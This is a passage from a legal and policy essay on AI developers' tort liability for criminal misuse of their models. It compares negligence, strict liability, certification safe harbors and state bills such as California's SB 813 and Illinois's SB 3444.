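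Weil argues that negligence covers only missing precautions, so a developer that took every available precaution but released a dangerous model anyway would not be negligent. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On that view, records proving that no better safeguards existed would not be a complete defence, because the jury could still find that a careful company would have waited. But judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether a company should have engaged in an activity at all, so a plaintiff who challenges the release itself takes a bigger risk than one who can identify a missing classifier.

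### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability may give a developer less reason than negligence would to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows what each step up in safety would cost and save.

| Regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm prevented by this step | Saving to a strictly liable firm |
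|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $10m | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $40m | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $150m | $800m | $20m |

Every step easily passes the Hand formula. Even the last one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. But the firm cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has, so under strict liability a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $50 million to it rather than $2 billion. The basic regime is still worth buying, but the advanced regime would cost another $40 million and save the firm only another $25 million, so the firm stops at the basic one.

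Negligence gives the firm a reason to go further, because a better regime makes a jury more likely to find that the firm took reasonable care and owes nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a significant incentive to adopt both of the costlier regimes, but his figures support only part of that claim. If a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care but not the basic one, the firm would choose the advanced regime, because it would cost $50 million and the basic one would cost $60 million ($10 million plus an expected $50 million in damages). But a jury that applied the Hand formula strictly would insist on the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million. No firm of this size would buy that for financial reasons alone, even if it guaranteed a win in court, because the expected loss with no safeguards is $100 million.

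Firms with more to lose behave better under both negligence and strict liability, but negligence has a modest advantage. If juries insist on the comprehensive regime, negligence makes it the cheapest choice for firms with more than $30 billion in assets, while strict liability does so only for firms with more than $37.5 billion.

The argument is stronger when a firm is choosing between risks of disasters of different sizes. Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion and two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other earns more but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage. A strictly liable firm loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chances with a jury. The firm's lawyers can use the same argument when they press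 its leaders for better testing.

Neither rule is adequate for harm on this scale. A developer that already faces a ruinous claim might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed, and van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation to cover harms larger than a developer could pay for.

### Custom, standards and statutes

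Jurors seldom have probabilities as neat as these, so knowing what other companies do helps them. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If a developer runs no classifiers on biology questions but its main rivals all do, that comparison may hurt its defense more than any expert's estimate of P.

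Following custom gives a defendant less protection. Kierans and colleagues recall *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case that Judge Hand also decided. Two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey after the tugs towing them, which had no working radio receivers, missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

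This rule is especially important in an industry with only a few leading firms, because those firms' practices are the custom. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures might go further. After a catastrophe, they could impose extra damages on a developer that lacked a specific precaution used by at least one comparable developer, if the omission plausibly caused the harm.

Choi is less sure that courts should judge AI developers by what they ought to have done. Doctors and lawyers are held to a standard of customary care, so a doctor who follows a recognised minority school isn't careless just because most doctors disagree with it. Choi thinks a similar standard arguably suits AI while practices are changing so fast, and points out that software engineers have argued for years over what counts as reasonable development without reaching agreement. Customary care would make safeguard records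 easier to judge, because the jury would only need to know whether a respectable part of the field worked the same way. It would also excuse developers for neglecting a safeguard that everyone else neglects, though Choi would still allow liability if the neglect was obvious even to a layperson.

Voluntary standards can help a jury if they are specific enough. Kierans and colleagues give the example of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks, but it seems unlikely to decide a misuse case. As Choi notes, NIST lists broad principles in the framework, such as safety, resilience and fairness, leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment", and admits that experts disagree about how to measure these things. Almost any developer could therefore claim to have followed the framework, and almost any plaintiff could dispute the claim. NIST's separate draft on misuse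 is more useful in court because it lists specific records, and a lawyer can check whether a developer kept them.

Statutes count for more than voluntary standards, but mostly as evidence against the defendant. Courts often treat a company's violation of a law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm she suffered. Compliance is some evidence of care, but a company that complied can still lose.

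### Published safety frameworks

California and New York have made developers' own safety frameworks part of this evidence. The California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer draws on national standards and industry best practices, decides which abilities are dangerous, reduces the risks, has outsiders assess them and responds to serious incidents. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same language for the duty to publish. Both laws apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

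The official penalties are small for companies of that size. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *SB 53*. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. A developer that breaks its own framework may therefore face a greater financial risk from a victim's lawsuit than from state penalties.

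Showing that a company broke its own internal rule has usually helped plaintiffs but not decided the case. Courts worry that companies would stop setting themselves high standards if every lapse counted as negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court repeated that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and that the breach is not even evidence of negligence if the rule required more than reasonable care. A developer could argue that its framework also required more than reasonable care.

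The new laws weaken that argument because they turn the company's promise into a legal duty. New York's *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026) penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A victim could therefore argue that the developer broke a safety statute as well as its own rule. California's Evidence Code presumes negligence if a defendant's violation of a statute caused the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to a person it was designed to protect.

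The developer can reasonably reply that the New York law creates no private right of action, so victims cannot sue under it, and that it preserves a developer's right to blame somebody else for the harm. These provisions don't clearly prevent a victim from citing a violation in an ordinary negligence suit, but a judge could take them as a sign that the legislature did not want violations to decide such suits.

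The other reply is that most misuse is outside the law's scope. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed type. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons qualifies as a listed type, but a cyberattack does so only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagine would meet neither requirement, because it does millions of dollars of damage rather than billions and a human criminal uses the model to build it. A framework's promises about other risks could still be evidence in such a case, but the victim would have trouble arguing that the statute was meant to protect her.

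SB 53 should give plaintiffs better records. A developer that redacts its published documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, so a victim can request it in discovery. The law also states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and the amended New York bill on the State Senate's website contains the same words. These passages suggest that neither legislature expected transparency to replace ordinary care.

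Companies write their own frameworks, so they can protect themselves by promising little or by using vague terms that are hard to violate. Negligence law partly remedies this, because a jury may compare a company's framework with its rivals' and find that a careful company would have promised and done more.

### Jurors, hindsight and experts

This argument assumes that jurors can weigh technical evidence sensibly. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede that judges and juries arguably lack the expertise to decide whether an AI developer took reasonable care. Courts usually make up for this with industry standards and expert witnesses. California's SB 813 of 2026 offers state-designated auditors as another solution.

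Hindsight bias is hard to correct. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski gave volunteers similar evidence about whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those asked to decide beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Jurors in a misuse case always know that the criminal succeeded. Dated records can help by showing what the developer knew and expected before release, but they may not help enough, since a procedure Kamin and Rachlinski tried for counteracting the bias made no significant difference.

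A victim may obtain thousands of pages of test results in discovery and still struggle to find a qualified expert willing to explain them to a jury. Many leading red-teaming organisations employ former staff of the big AI companies, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these experts still have friends at these companies and hold shares in them. The organisations also rely on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models, so they could lose their work if they testify for a victim. Academics, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

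Ramakrishnan relies on judges to prevent some of the mistakes that would hurt developers. Judges can limit the duty of care or rule early that no reasonable jury could find a breach. Without these checks, fear of wrong verdicts could lead companies to withhold useful abilities. But the checks don't help a victim who has no expert, and the judge may know no more about classifiers than the jurors would.

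### The malfunction doctrine

To help victims, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find in her favour without further evidence that the developer was careless. She would not need an expert witness to establish breach. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

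The idea has a long history in negligence law under the name *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain how it fell. The modern American version applies to the types of accident that ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

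Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. The model might do something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, violate a clear expectation of safety, or act against the developer's specific intentions. His main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. A chatbot that does either has obviously malfunctioned, and its developer probably failed to test for the behaviour or knew about it and released the model anyway.

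Jailbreaks fit the doctrine less well. If a developer's published rules prohibit help with computer worms and the model helps write one, it has acted against the developer's intentions, so on the broadest definition every successful jailbreak is a malfunction. But one successful jailbreak, like one classifier miss, is weak evidence of carelessness. Courts could sensibly let the inference of carelessness depend on how hard the criminal had to work. A model that writes a worm when simply asked for one has malfunctioned in the way the doctrine requires. If a skilled attacker needed 50 hours to get the same code, the victim should probably have to produce some evidence of what the developer did wrong.

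The doctrine would also shift the need for safeguard records to the developer. Once the victim reached the jury by showing a clear malfunction, the developer would have to present its red-team reports and response logs to persuade jurors that it had been careful. A developer without good records would struggle to do that, particularly under the stronger version of the doctrine. But it would still have some chance of winning, so it would keep an incentive to limit a ruinous disaster. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

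One drawback is that victims would have less need to investigate. Plaintiffs' lawyers have uncovered dangers in other industries, and one study Ramakrishnan cites found that private lawsuits directly helped start car recalls. If a chat transcript is enough to reach a jury, fewer lawyers may search a developer's files for the reason its safeguards failed. Ramakrishnan thinks the loss would be modest because evidence of serious wrongdoing can still bring punitive damages. He also considers it unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

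## The case for giving documented safeguards legal protection

Under negligence law, a developer learns whether its safeguards were good enough only when a jury decides, perhaps years after it released the model. To give developers an answer sooner, supporters of legal protection would have experts set a standard and check whether developers meet it. The law would then limit lawsuits against those that do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a detailed version of this proposal. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which was sponsoring a similar bill in California. OpenAI later backed a much looser scheme in Illinois.

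### Lawsuits as a way to set standards

Ball thinks tort law can deal with many of the harms that AI will cause, but not with users' misuse of general-purpose models. This is partly because courts are slow and inconsistent. Few cases reach trial, and courts have made very different awards for similar injuries in those that do. The first real standards for AI safeguards might therefore come from a few juries with no expertise, in whichever cases happened to reach trial. He also worries that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with Chinese ones, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

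Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's account, victims receive roughly half of the money that defendants pay, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal alternative to suing vaccine makers, delivers an estimated 85 percent to victims. That comparison supports a compensation fund, but Ball doesn't propose one. Under the full version of his plan, a person harmed by a criminal using a certified developer's model would get nothing from the developer without proving something worse than ordinary carelessness.

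Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company used Manus in a way that harmed somebody, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, even if it played only a small part in the harm.

The more philosophical part of the argument compares AI with the telephone network and the power grid. Victims of a telephone swindle cannot sue the phone company, and it would make no sense to sue a power company because a criminal used electricity. Ball imagines that humans are still basically apes until somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. The question is whether the finder, if she sells the water, should be liable for everything people do with their intelligence. Every human act involves intelligence, so it is hard to name a misuse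 that she could not have foreseen.

Negligence law does not make developers pay for every foreseeable misuse, though this would be a good objection to a rule that did. The owner of the spring would be liable only if she had failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as turning away a customer who said he was planning a murder. AI developers can take more such precautions than phone companies can, because they can screen requests and refuse them. Ball lists resisting jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. He also acknowledges that many of the older platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison therefore supports replacing lawsuits with some other form of oversight, but not abolishing them without a replacement.

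Models with published weights are a harder case, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Ball predicts that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for developers of these models, since closed models can always have stronger safeguards. That probably overstates the problem, because a jury applying the Hand formula could count the lost benefits of openness as part of the burden of keeping a model closed. But a developer could hardly rely on every jury to do so.

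### Certification in return for immunity

Under Ball's plan, a state or federal commission licenses private standards bodies, which developers can choose to join. Each body publishes technical standards for safety and security, certifies developers that meet them, and audits each developer once a year. A certified developer has a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models, so victims cannot sue it for ordinary negligence. The developer loses this protection if its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (roughly, extremely careless), and the private body can revoke it for non-compliance.

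The safe harbor applies only to misuse and only to tort claims. If a developer's own model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. Anyone with a claim under civil rights or consumer protection statutes could also sue.

The developer would need safeguard records earlier than it does now, to satisfy the private body before any harm occurred. After a crime, the victim would want them mainly to prove recklessness or deceit, for example by showing that the developer had knowingly submitted test results from a stronger classifier than the one it deployed.

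Ball wants several private bodies to compete to certify developers, which creates a risk that developers will pick the most lenient. Under his proposal, if the commission finds a body negligent, it can cancel the body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But if most of the leading companies used the same body, cancelling its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might be reluctant to do it.

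Legislators could also offer weaker protection. Ball suggests that the safe harbor might apply only up to a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Legislators could instead offer only the presumption, whatever the size of the harm, but Ball expects that some companies might then decline to take part.

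Suppose certification costs a developer $30 million a year in extra testing. If a full safe harbor saves it $50 million a year in expected damages and legal fees, it has a financial reason to join. If a presumption saves it only $10 million, it stays out, and nobody benefits from the extra testing. But part of the $50 million is compensation that victims would otherwise have received, so the full safe harbor is more likely to attract developers but also costs victims more.

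### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in March 2025. His office's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* describes a voluntary scheme in which private panels of experts would certify AI developers, making them "eligible for certain legal protections". It quotes praise from Ball and from Gillian Hadfield, who liked the combination of private expertise and public oversight. Hadfield is a Johns Hopkins professor whose work on competing private regulators was one of Ball's main sources.

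According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill created an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every element of it. A defendant could use it against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct, if a private body had certified the model or application at the time of the injury.

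The bill went well beyond Ball's design. It protected companies that deployed a certified model as well as the model's developer, covered more than misuse, and had no exception for recklessness or gross negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer.

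Plaintiffs' lawyers and civil society groups criticized the legal protection. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had complied with a good standard, and that victims should not lose their rights because a private body had set a poor one. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute warned that a developer under commercial pressure could recklessly cut corners and still escape liability. It asked legislators to regulate AI like other dangerous products.

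The California Senate Judiciary Committee shared many of these concerns. It predicted a "check-the-box" approach in which certified developers would have little economic reason to look for new dangers or do more than certification required. It also thought certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. It observed that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

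Much of the technology industry opposed the bill too, but for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care". TechNet, a trade association, feared that the industry would have too little influence over the standards.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. This version, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), was much weaker. Any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it, so it would probably have changed the outcome of few cases. It might not have made litigation more predictable either. According to a fiscal analysis in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the presumption could encourage additional claims and make court proceedings more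 complex.

By January 2026, amendments had also removed the presumption. The successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show this deletion and a new plan for a state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations". Fathom still promoted the bill as "legal risk mitigation", but TechNet now complained that it lacked clear incentives. Both Ball and TechNet recognized that a voluntary scheme needs to give companies an incentive to take part.

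The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7, and the Assembly changed it again. McNerney accepted several amendments at a hearing in July, including the wording on lawsuits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). By then the Consumer Attorneys were no longer listed as registered opponents. The remaining opponents were business groups, which complained about conflicting state standards and questioned whether a seven-member commission could know enough to write standards.

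The slimmer law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has no commission. Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire such an organization, and failure to comply with a standard does not create liability by itself. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, which from 2029 will bar unregistered auditors from conducting certain AI audits. The Business Software Alliance opposed both because it feared California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

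Under Section 8898.4(b), if a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that somebody has performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can expect to tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find that the developer was careless. Courts would probably have admitted most such audits anyway, so the clause mainly avoids arguments about whether the jury may hear of them. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could do something close to this without a new law.

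The wording is slightly odd because it makes an audit relevant whether or not the result was good, so a victim could presumably use the clause to introduce a damning audit. The clause also has no effect until the state identifies some standards, which may take until 2028.

### A shield for catastrophes in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), filed by Senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026, offered full immunity with much less outside scrutiny. It applied to "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost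 above $100 million.

To qualify for legal protection, a developer had to have not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and to have published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for critical harms, what safeguards it used, how it judged their effectiveness, whether outsiders assessed them, and how it would monitor the model after release. The transparency report had to summarise the results for the specific model and what the developer had done about any risks. The developer could redact trade secrets, proprietary information and details that would compromise the model's security.

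The bill also required the developer to have followed its protocol, but only before the model's release. A company that had promised to fix serious jailbreaks within a week could have ignored one for a month and kept its immunity, unless a court found the delay reckless. The bill set no minimum standard for safeguards, so a developer that accurately reported weak classifiers would have qualified as easily as one with strong classifiers. A developer could also have skipped the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.

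Two other routes to immunity involved more scrutiny. A developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models. It could instead sign an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for testing and let the government release information about the results, though the bill did not require good results.

SB 3444 protected developers only when the damage was very large, which is when Ball would reduce their protection. If a model had helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon that killed or injured 20 people, the victims could have sued for ordinary negligence. If there had been 200 victims, they would have had to prove recklessness or intent, or that the developer had failed to meet the publication conditions. If a human criminal had used a model to write a worm that did $2 billion of damage, the bill would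 not have protected the developer, because the case involved neither a listed weapon nor an autonomous model.

PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, arguing that inconsistent state rules could create friction without doing much for safety. A company spokesperson said approaches like the bill's focus on reducing serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. These are reasons to have consistent safety rules, but they do not explain why a careless developer should owe nothing to the victims of a catastrophe as long as it was not reckless.

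*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil called publication a very weak requirement for near-total protection. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Critics also cited a poll by an advocacy group, the Secure AI project, in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As the group described it, the poll question did not mention any conditions, so the result is weak evidence of what people think about protection that a company has to earn.

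Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. That bill would have required developers to write, follow and publish a plan for public safety and child protection (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Munis adds that developers would have been liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3444, by contrast, treated publishing and following a safety plan as a way to earn immunity.

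Cunningham said in April that broad liability relief was "highly unlikely" to survive in the final version. SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 was still in committee a week earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year. The audits start in 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). MultiState's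 *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the rest of the law nearly identical to those of California and New York, which OpenAI has endorsed as the basis for a de facto national standard. A legislature can therefore require audits without offering immunity in exchange, which weakens one of the main arguments for a voluntary scheme.

### Narrower defences and federal proposals

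The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through red-teaming or other testing. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on managing AI risks or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, whereas in a negligence suit the same discovery could become evidence against them. But only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence applies to state penalties and not to a victim's negligence claim. The act also protects a company when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, whether or not the company has test records.

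Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots gives a supplier an affirmative defence only if it has written a safety policy, filed it with the state and kept records of how it developed the chatbot. The supplier must also have been following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy has to provide for testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than a licensed therapist would. This gives a court a benchmark for the safeguards. However, the law concerns people who use chatbots for therapy, not strangers whom a user harms.

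Colorado's 2024 AI Act presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters if the developer complied with the act's duties, including those on documentation and disclosure. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The legislature postponed it and has since replaced it.

US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve their clients. In return, a developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, the specification that governs the model's behaviour and a model card describing how it tested the model and what the model can and cannot do. A developer would lose the protection through recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill relies on a trained professional to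 read the documents and check the model's work. Relying on the user makes little sense for misuse, because a criminal who reads about a model's weaknesses is likely to exploit them.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models, without requiring developers to keep any record of safeguards. PPC Land explains that the recommendations have no legal force, and quotes the administration's view that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It is unclear whether a ban on penalties would also prevent victims from suing for compensation, because that would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If the ban did prevent these suits, a developer with no safeguards would be as protected from them as one with years of red-team reports. Ball's comparison with telephones and electricity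 gives little support to this proposal, since companies in those industries accepted heavy regulation along with their protection.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft from June 2026, adapts SB 813's system of auditors for enforcement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would have to hire federally licensed verification organizations twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could refer problems to the attorney general.

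| Law or proposal | Record required | Protection given | Harms and plaintiffs covered | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Certification with yearly audits | Safe harbor, or a presumption as a fallback | Tort claims over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or lost certification |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Certification at the time of injury | Complete defence | Injury and property damage, any plaintiff | Intentional misconduct |
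| SB 813, May 2025 | Certification at the time of injury | Presumption of reasonable care | The same claims, against developers only | Contrary evidence |
| SB 813 as signed | Audit to an identified standard | None, but the audit counts as evidence | Any suit over harm from an AI system | Stronger evidence of carelessness |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Published protocol and transparency report | Immunity | Listed catastrophes, any plaintiff | Intent, recklessness or breach of the protocol before release |
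| Texas | Discovery of the violation through testing or review | No liability under the act | Violations of the act, attorney general only | Discovery by other means |
| Utah | Filed policy and development records | Affirmative defence | Certain claims over mental-health chatbots | Failure to follow the policy |
| Colorado, 2024 (replaced) | Compliance with the act's duties | Presumption of reasonable care | Discrimination, attorney general only | Proof of carelessness |
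| RISE Act (bill) | Current model card and specification | Immunity | Errors in professionals' work for clients | Recklessness or wilful misconduct |
| White House, March 2026 | None | Bar on state penalties | Unlawful conduct by third parties | No safeguard failure |

### Paying for documents or for safeguards

Critics object that some of these schemes reward a company for publishing documents, however bad its safeguards are. This is true of SB 3444. If one developer pays a contractor for two days of red-teaming and another pays for 4,000 hours, both get the same immunity as long as they publish accurate summaries and follow their protocols until release. A company that knew its safeguards were hopeless and released the model anyway would lose immunity under the exception for recklessness. But the exception would also give the first developer a reason not to pay for a third day of testing,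 which might reveal that its safeguards were hopeless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee similarly pointed out that the original SB 813 gave companies an incentive not to examine a certified model's dangers, in case somebody later accused them of causing harm intentionally.

Supporters of certification have a good reply, because Ball's plan gives a developer no legal protection merely for publishing its safeguards. The developer has to meet a standard meant to be higher than ordinary care, and the private body checks every year that it still does. Certification also applies before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards, and only if the victim can afford one. A developer that now expects most victims never to sue might well take more care in order to keep its certificate.

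That reply assumes that outside assessors can recognise good safeguards and that the standard is updated as quickly as attacks change. Suppose that a month after its yearly audit, a certified developer learns of a new kind of jailbreak. A classifier that blocks it would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm before the next audit. Under the Hand formula, a developer that did not build it would be negligent. In the safe harbor, the developer would have no financial reason to build it to protect victims, unless the certifier's rules already required it or a court would consider the omission grossly negligent. When the Judiciary Committee described certification as a ceiling on safety rather than a floor, it had this problem in mind.

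Ball's private bodies could avoid some of this by writing rules about how developers respond to problems instead of listing safeguards. They could require a developer to assess every credible jailbreak report within a day and fix serious weaknesses within a set time, and could suspend its certificate if it missed a deadline. Ball expects certifiers to eventually use AI agents to automate monitoring, which would make such rules easier to enforce between audits. A safe harbor that depends on what the developer does after release would be much easier to defend than SB 3444, under which nothing the developer did after release mattered except recklessness.

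It is still unclear whether developers would take more care under certification than under ordinary negligence law. No AI developer has yet operated under a scheme like Ball's, so the closest evidence comes from safe harbors in fields such as medicine and copyright. Much depends on how high the standard is. If it requires no more care than fear of lawsuits would have produced, victims lose their claims without any gain in public safety.

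Now that Illinois requires audits, the better argument for protection is predictability, which the law can provide without full immunity. A legislature could have courts presume that a developer with a good audit took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than usual. A careful developer would then have a good chance of winning, and victims could still sue a careless one.

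The presumption should also apply only to the topics and languages that the auditors tested. None of the broad shields has this limit. Under the original SB 813, one certificate for a model would have covered every injury the model caused, including injuries from dangers nobody had tested for.

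## The case for liability that does not depend on care

A developer can take every known precaution and still fail to stop a criminal. Under negligence law, it would then usually owe the victim nothing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks the developer should pay anyway, because otherwise the victim bears a risk that someone else chose to create.

### Failures that nobody knows how to prevent

In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some AI failures "arise not from inadequate precautions but from emergent behaviors" that scientists cannot yet predict or prevent. If nobody can tell a court what the developer should have done differently, the developer wins. Weil is writing about models that behave dangerously in unexpected ways, but the argument also fits some jailbreaks. For example, expert red-teamers broke an Anthropic classifier design that had survived the company's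 bounty programme. If a criminal had broken it first, his victim might have struggled to name a better classifier the company could have used.

The economic part of the argument comes from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), which treats AI risk as a negative externality, a cost that a company's activity imposes on other people. The textbook remedy is to make the company pay that cost. Weil argues that negligence law does this badly because it only requires well-established safety practices. Suppose standard safeguards leave $50 million a year in expected damage from misuse, and $10 million of research would find a way to halve it. A strictly liable developer would save $25 million a year in expected damages by funding the research, while one that already wins its negligence cases would save nothing. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply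 because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

Strict liability also affects decisions that judges rarely let juries question. Economists use the example of a driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier. Even if he drives carefully, he exposes more pedestrians to danger, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the trip itself negligent. If he had to pay for every accident he caused, he would weigh the view against the risk. Weil thinks negligence law similarly fails to cover the decision to release a frontier model.

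The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a model bill that campaigners wrote for state legislatures, would put this idea into law by classing frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous, partly on the ground that reasonable care cannot remove the danger. In a short case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. Discovery only partly solves this problem.

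### Whether releasing the model was careless

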